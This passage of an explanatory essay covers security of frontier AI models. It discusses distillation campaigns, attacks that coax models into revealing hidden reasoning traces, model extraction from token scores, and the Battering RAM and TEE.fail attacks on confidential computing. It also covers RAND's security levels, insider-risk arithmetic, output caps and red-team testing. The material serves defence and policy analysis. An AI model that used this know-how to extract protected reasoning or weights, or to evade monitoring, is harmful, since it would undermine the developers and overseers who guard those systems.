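Hidden reasoning traces have also leaked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation, begun in early July, that manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning without breaking its encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. In October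 the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's API that had let Xint's researchers obtain raw traces from frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The strongest official accusation came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

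The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how much the companies wanted the data but not how much they gained from it. Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 was released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot, even though GPT-oss-20b is an open-weight model.

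Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also has a stake in the answer, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, likewise presents distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make up for their shortage of computing power.

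When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The six companies do not seem to have published a detailed reply.

The campaigns almost certainly happened, since Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers and OpenAI reported similar activity. It is much less clear how much they contributed. The number of exchanges is not a reliable measure, because Moonshot, which had about a quarter of MiniMax's total in February, went on to release the leading open-weight model. A company also needs a capable model of its own, and the chips to train it, to learn much from another model's answers. Distillation probably sped up the companies' progress considerably, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the core of their work.

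For a state that wants to catch up commercially, distillation is a cheaper and less risky substitute for stealing weights, though it can't copy models whose developers don't sell access to them. It is less useful to the kind of terrorist group that worries Nevo most, because the model still refuses dangerous requests made through the API, and training a capable student model takes skill and equipment. But such a group could benefit if a company distilled a dangerous ability into a model without safeguards and then published the weights.

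### Query limits, monitoring and randomness

Limits on queries work best when an attack needs many queries from one place. Card makers stopped the first SIM attack by limiting queries, but the limit was useless once an attack needed only eight. Distillers spread their queries across many accounts. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, divided among 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. A limit low enough to stop that would drive away paying customers.

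Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. This has exposed large campaigns, but Anthropic also found one reseller of access running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller mixed distillation with unrelated requests and replaced accounts as they were banned. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that the same queries can have harmless purposes. The totals Anthropic reported kept rising after it announced its defences in February, perhaps because it got better at finding campaigns or because the campaigns grew. Either way, its monitoring did not deter them.

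Nevo mentioned added randomness, or "fuzzing", as a defence against extraction but said there was little data on how well it works. Carlini and colleagues concluded that enough noise in the scores would stop their attack but might make the model less useful. They also found the attack ten times cheaper when users could both adjust and view token probabilities, so forbidding the combination is a simple precaution. Neither measure protects much against distillation, which works from ordinary text. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend countering distillation by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but the agencies also say the distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

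The best figures are for protecting reasoning traces. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei. Those figures cover only the attacks OpenAI tested, and Xint's discovery shows that outsiders can find others. O’Shei objects that honest customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. A distiller who never sees a trace can still train on the final answers, which the company can't hide because it sells them.

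## Security levels and the defences Nevo recommends

A developer can sell its model's answers without letting anyone read the weights. RAND sorts its advice on protecting the weights into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the attacker grade with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login step, such as a code sent by text message; a log of who opens the weights |
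| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; an outside firm tests the defences |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
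| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all copies except those that serve customers; eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, whereas for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that it can. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

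The benchmarks contain 167 measures. Nevo didn't expect every company to adopt exactly these, but thought each would need something comparable. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they would work poorly as a checklist because security fails at its weakest point. A company could have excellent defences against hackers and still lose its model through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. The benchmarks are still more specific than general standards such as the one from NIST, the American standards agency, which let each organisation define its own requirements. Companies can then reach very different conclusions about what is secure, and the public would also be harmed if a frontier developer got it wrong.

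RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5, especially over measures that would reduce a company's productivity. They agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which provided the most protection, so a company that has adopted 90% of a list can't assume it has 90% of the protection.

In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible". It thought off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and the copies of a model that serve customers have to stay connected. RAND recommended developing secure hardware with an interface built for machine learning, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Some measures could take years, so it advised companies in a hurry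 to start on those while still completing the lower levels.

### Fewer people with full access

When asked for the most important step, Nevo said a company should first gather all copies of the weights into a system that controls who may use them, records every use and prevents simple copying. In 2024 he thought AI companies were working towards this but had not done it comprehensively. He said the company should then cut the number of people who can read the weights in full. Even at the labs he considered most serious about security, hundreds of people had access.

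He argued that no chief executive has 50 employees whom they could trust, with at least 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. But suppose one did. If each of n people has a probability p of never leaking, and the risks are independent, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − pⁿ

If 50 people each have a 98% chance of not leaking, the chance of a leak is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). For ten people it is about 18%, and for 200 it is about 98%.

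Nevo's figure of 2% per person is an illustration, and he didn't say what period it covers. It is probably too high for the few years before the interview. With hundreds of people able to read the weights, a 2% risk from each would have made a leak at a leading lab almost certain, yet the only leaks he named were of two models that their developers had barely guarded. Some thefts may have stayed secret, though, and the temptation grows as models become more valuable.

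The assumption of independence matters more, because employees of one company share its culture, vetting and enemies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign agency mounts a serious recruitment campaign, that each employee then has a 20% chance of giving in, and that nobody leaks otherwise. Each person's risk is still 2%, but the chance of at least one leak among 50 people falls to about 10%. Among ten people it is still about 9%, so cutting the list from 50 to ten would achieve very little. Real risks are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, because people also have their own debts and grievances. A shorter list should therefore help, but by less than Nevo's formula implies.

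Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions can also help. Under Nevo's assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 50 would be willing to leak is about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other. Anthropic included such a rule in the measures it introduced in 2025 with ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels".

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to something like the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo called it "a very painful tradeoff", because model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers need the weights for their work. He recommended letting them use the weights without being able to copy them.

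### Three safer ways to use the weights

Customers already work this way when they use an API. For employees, Nevo proposed three kinds of interface.

With approved code, security experts check each program, and the server runs only those they approve. A company might offer its staff 50 such programs, for answering questions, fine-tuning and so on. The checking is hard. RAND points out that a program that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly until they had all the weights. RAND's own example of an acceptable program may also be too permissive. It allows a model to return its raw scores for each token, and Carlini and colleagues used such scores to recover the last layer of OpenAI's models.

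With capped output, researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but the results come back slowly. Nevo suggested a limit of 100 bits per second on all output, because a thief could disguise weights as something else. At that rate, a model of 10 trillion bits would take about 3,200 years to copy. He thought people can't take in more than 100 bits per second anyway. A chart sent as a one-megabyte picture would take 22 hours, so the server would have to send only the data points, and the researcher's own computer would draw the chart.

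The cap has to apply to all channels combined. If 1,000 accounts could each draw 100 bits per second, stealing the full model would take only about three years, and stealing a version stored at 4 bits per weight would take less than ten months. The cap also cannot protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would get out in under three seconds, so the researcher's code must never be able to reach the key. The cap cannot cover the public product either. Nevo estimates that ChatGPT sends out 100 billion bits a day, which is more than a million bits per second and over 11,000 times his limit.

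RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group on bulk copying through a capped channel, but it doesn't show whether researchers could tolerate 100 bits a second. Nevo's team offered a cap because some researchers said they disliked being restricted to approved programs. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so at least one frontier developer finds some form of the idea workable, though not necessarily one as strict as Nevo's.

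His last option was a sealed room for the rare work that needs heavy, unrestricted use of the weights. Some researchers say this includes certain kinds of interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, though others dispute it. People in the room could do whatever they wanted on an isolated network, but they could not bring in USB sticks or leave with the data.

### Confidential computing

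Companies routinely encrypt data while sending and storing it. But to run a model they normally have to decrypt its weights first, and an intruder already in the system can wait until then to steal them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A protected environment, often on a separate chip, holds the decryption key and accepts only code with an approved digital signature. It decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the output. The approved code has no function for releasing the decrypted weights, so even an administrator of the server should be unable to read them.

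Homomorphic encryption, a more ambitious method, performs calculations on data without ever decrypting it, but Nevo said it was far too slow and restrictive for large neural networks. Confidential computing adds little overhead once the infrastructure exists, and he was surprised by how uniformly the experts supported it. RAND reported overwhelming agreement on only two points, the use of confidential computing and the need for modern, well-built basic security.

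Nevo warned against treating confidential computing as a "silver bullet", and RAND includes it in SL4 but doesn't consider it enough for SL5. It does nothing against extraction or distillation, since the chip still outputs the model's answers. It also doesn't protect against hardware tampering before delivery or against the people who decide which code to sign, and stopping side-channel attacks takes extra work. Nevo added that Nvidia's threat model for the H100, then the only GPU to support the technique, excluded all physical attacks.

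Nevo described 2024's confidential computing hardware as "not really ready for prime time". Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also supports confidential computing and can encrypt the links between GPUs. Frontier models need those links because they are too large for a single chip. The lack of suitable hardware is therefore less of an obstacle than it was.

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published two cheap attacks that exploit the physical weakness by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to defeat protections on Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail worked on newer memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000, and recovered the keys that a processor uses to prove that it is genuine and running approved code. An owner normally releases the key that decrypts the weights only after receiving such a proof, so an attacker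 who can forge one might obtain the weights without breaking their encryption. The researchers showed that TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which depends on the processor beside them.

Both attacks require physical access to the server. A developer that runs its models in a well-guarded building therefore still gains a lot from confidential computing, particularly against remote hackers. It gains less when the model runs on a customer's or partner's premises, where the developer may need the protection most. RAND's SL4 also requires stricter guarding and bans devices near the machines, and the 2025 attacks make those measures look as important as the chip.

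### Paying people to break in

Nevo's last recommendation was that companies test all their other defences by hiring a talented team to try to steal the weights. There is no good way to prove from first principles that a system is secure, and one badly written line of code can undo the other defences. This security red-teaming differs from the red-teaming AI companies more often talk about, in which testers look for dangerous abilities in a model.

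A weak test can give false reassurance. Nevo's example was a team that spends 30 minutes on a system and then claims it will be safe from Russia for the next five years. The testers need time, money, tools, and knowledge of buildings and people as well as software. The company shouldn't tell its security staff when the test is happening, because the test is partly meant to check whether they notice.

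No company can afford to test its defences by imitating a state operation with 1,000 people, so Nevo suggested giving the testers some of what such an operation would obtain. They might start with stolen login details, a description of the defences, and three cards, each of which lets them treat one obstacle as overcome, as if they had a zero-day for it. If they then reach the weights, the company can't object that they had help, because a strong attacker could get the same advantages on its own.

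Nevo also wanted red teams' pay to depend on whether they succeed. Some companies had told him that their red teams always get in but that the defenders always detect them. That is weak evidence of good detection if the testers are paid only for getting in, since they have no reason to hide. For a government or the public to rely on the results, the team has to come from outside the company. RAND introduces outside testing at SL2, and at SL3 it asks for an elite, well-funded external team with access to designs and code.

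A successful test break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of security, especially against states, because testers can't threaten an employee's family or spend years placing an agent. Such tests may be getting cheaper, though. In September 2026, "white hat" hackers, who break into systems to expose weaknesses, used Anthropic's software to reach internal data at OpenAI, according to Sputnik's *White Hat Hackers Breached OpenAI Using Anthropic's Software* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying a Financial Times report. Access to internal data also does not imply access to weights. But if outsiders can do this with a commercial model, a developer can run such tests far more often than Nevo could have expected in 2024.

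### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, one of RAND's experts in 2024, said the labs could do much more and should be required to.

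Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because much of SL3 concerns internal matters, such as how employees use the weights, which outsiders can hardly judge. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in August, when it wrote that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, though it said it was investing heavily to improve.

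Anthropic's ASL-3 is a weaker standard than RAND's SL3, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminals. A company could fully meet ASL-3 and still be "just below" SL3.

If the ratings are right, criminals and terrorist groups would probably struggle to steal the weights directly, which addresses much of what Nevo feared. But a single rating doesn't show which measures are missing. If those include protections against insiders, an employee could still give the model to a group that couldn't have broken in itself.

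Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommend roughly SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. They recommend only SL2 for a model that could give low-skilled people significant help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, which looks too low if RAND is right to place well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3.

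Companies may have to rebuild their data centres to move beyond SL3. RAND warns that SL4 may require a different design, and at that level it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. A 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that thieves could steal models from today's leading data centres, and probably from those under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, warned that dozens of sites could be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. If he is right, every data centre a company builds to current standards makes SL4 and SL5 more expensive to reach.

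Outside reviewers with proper access could settle the dispute about the ratings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of its risk reports, which discuss weight security. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The audits will help protect weights only if they cover weight security and the auditors can see the internal systems that Anthropic says RAND could not see.
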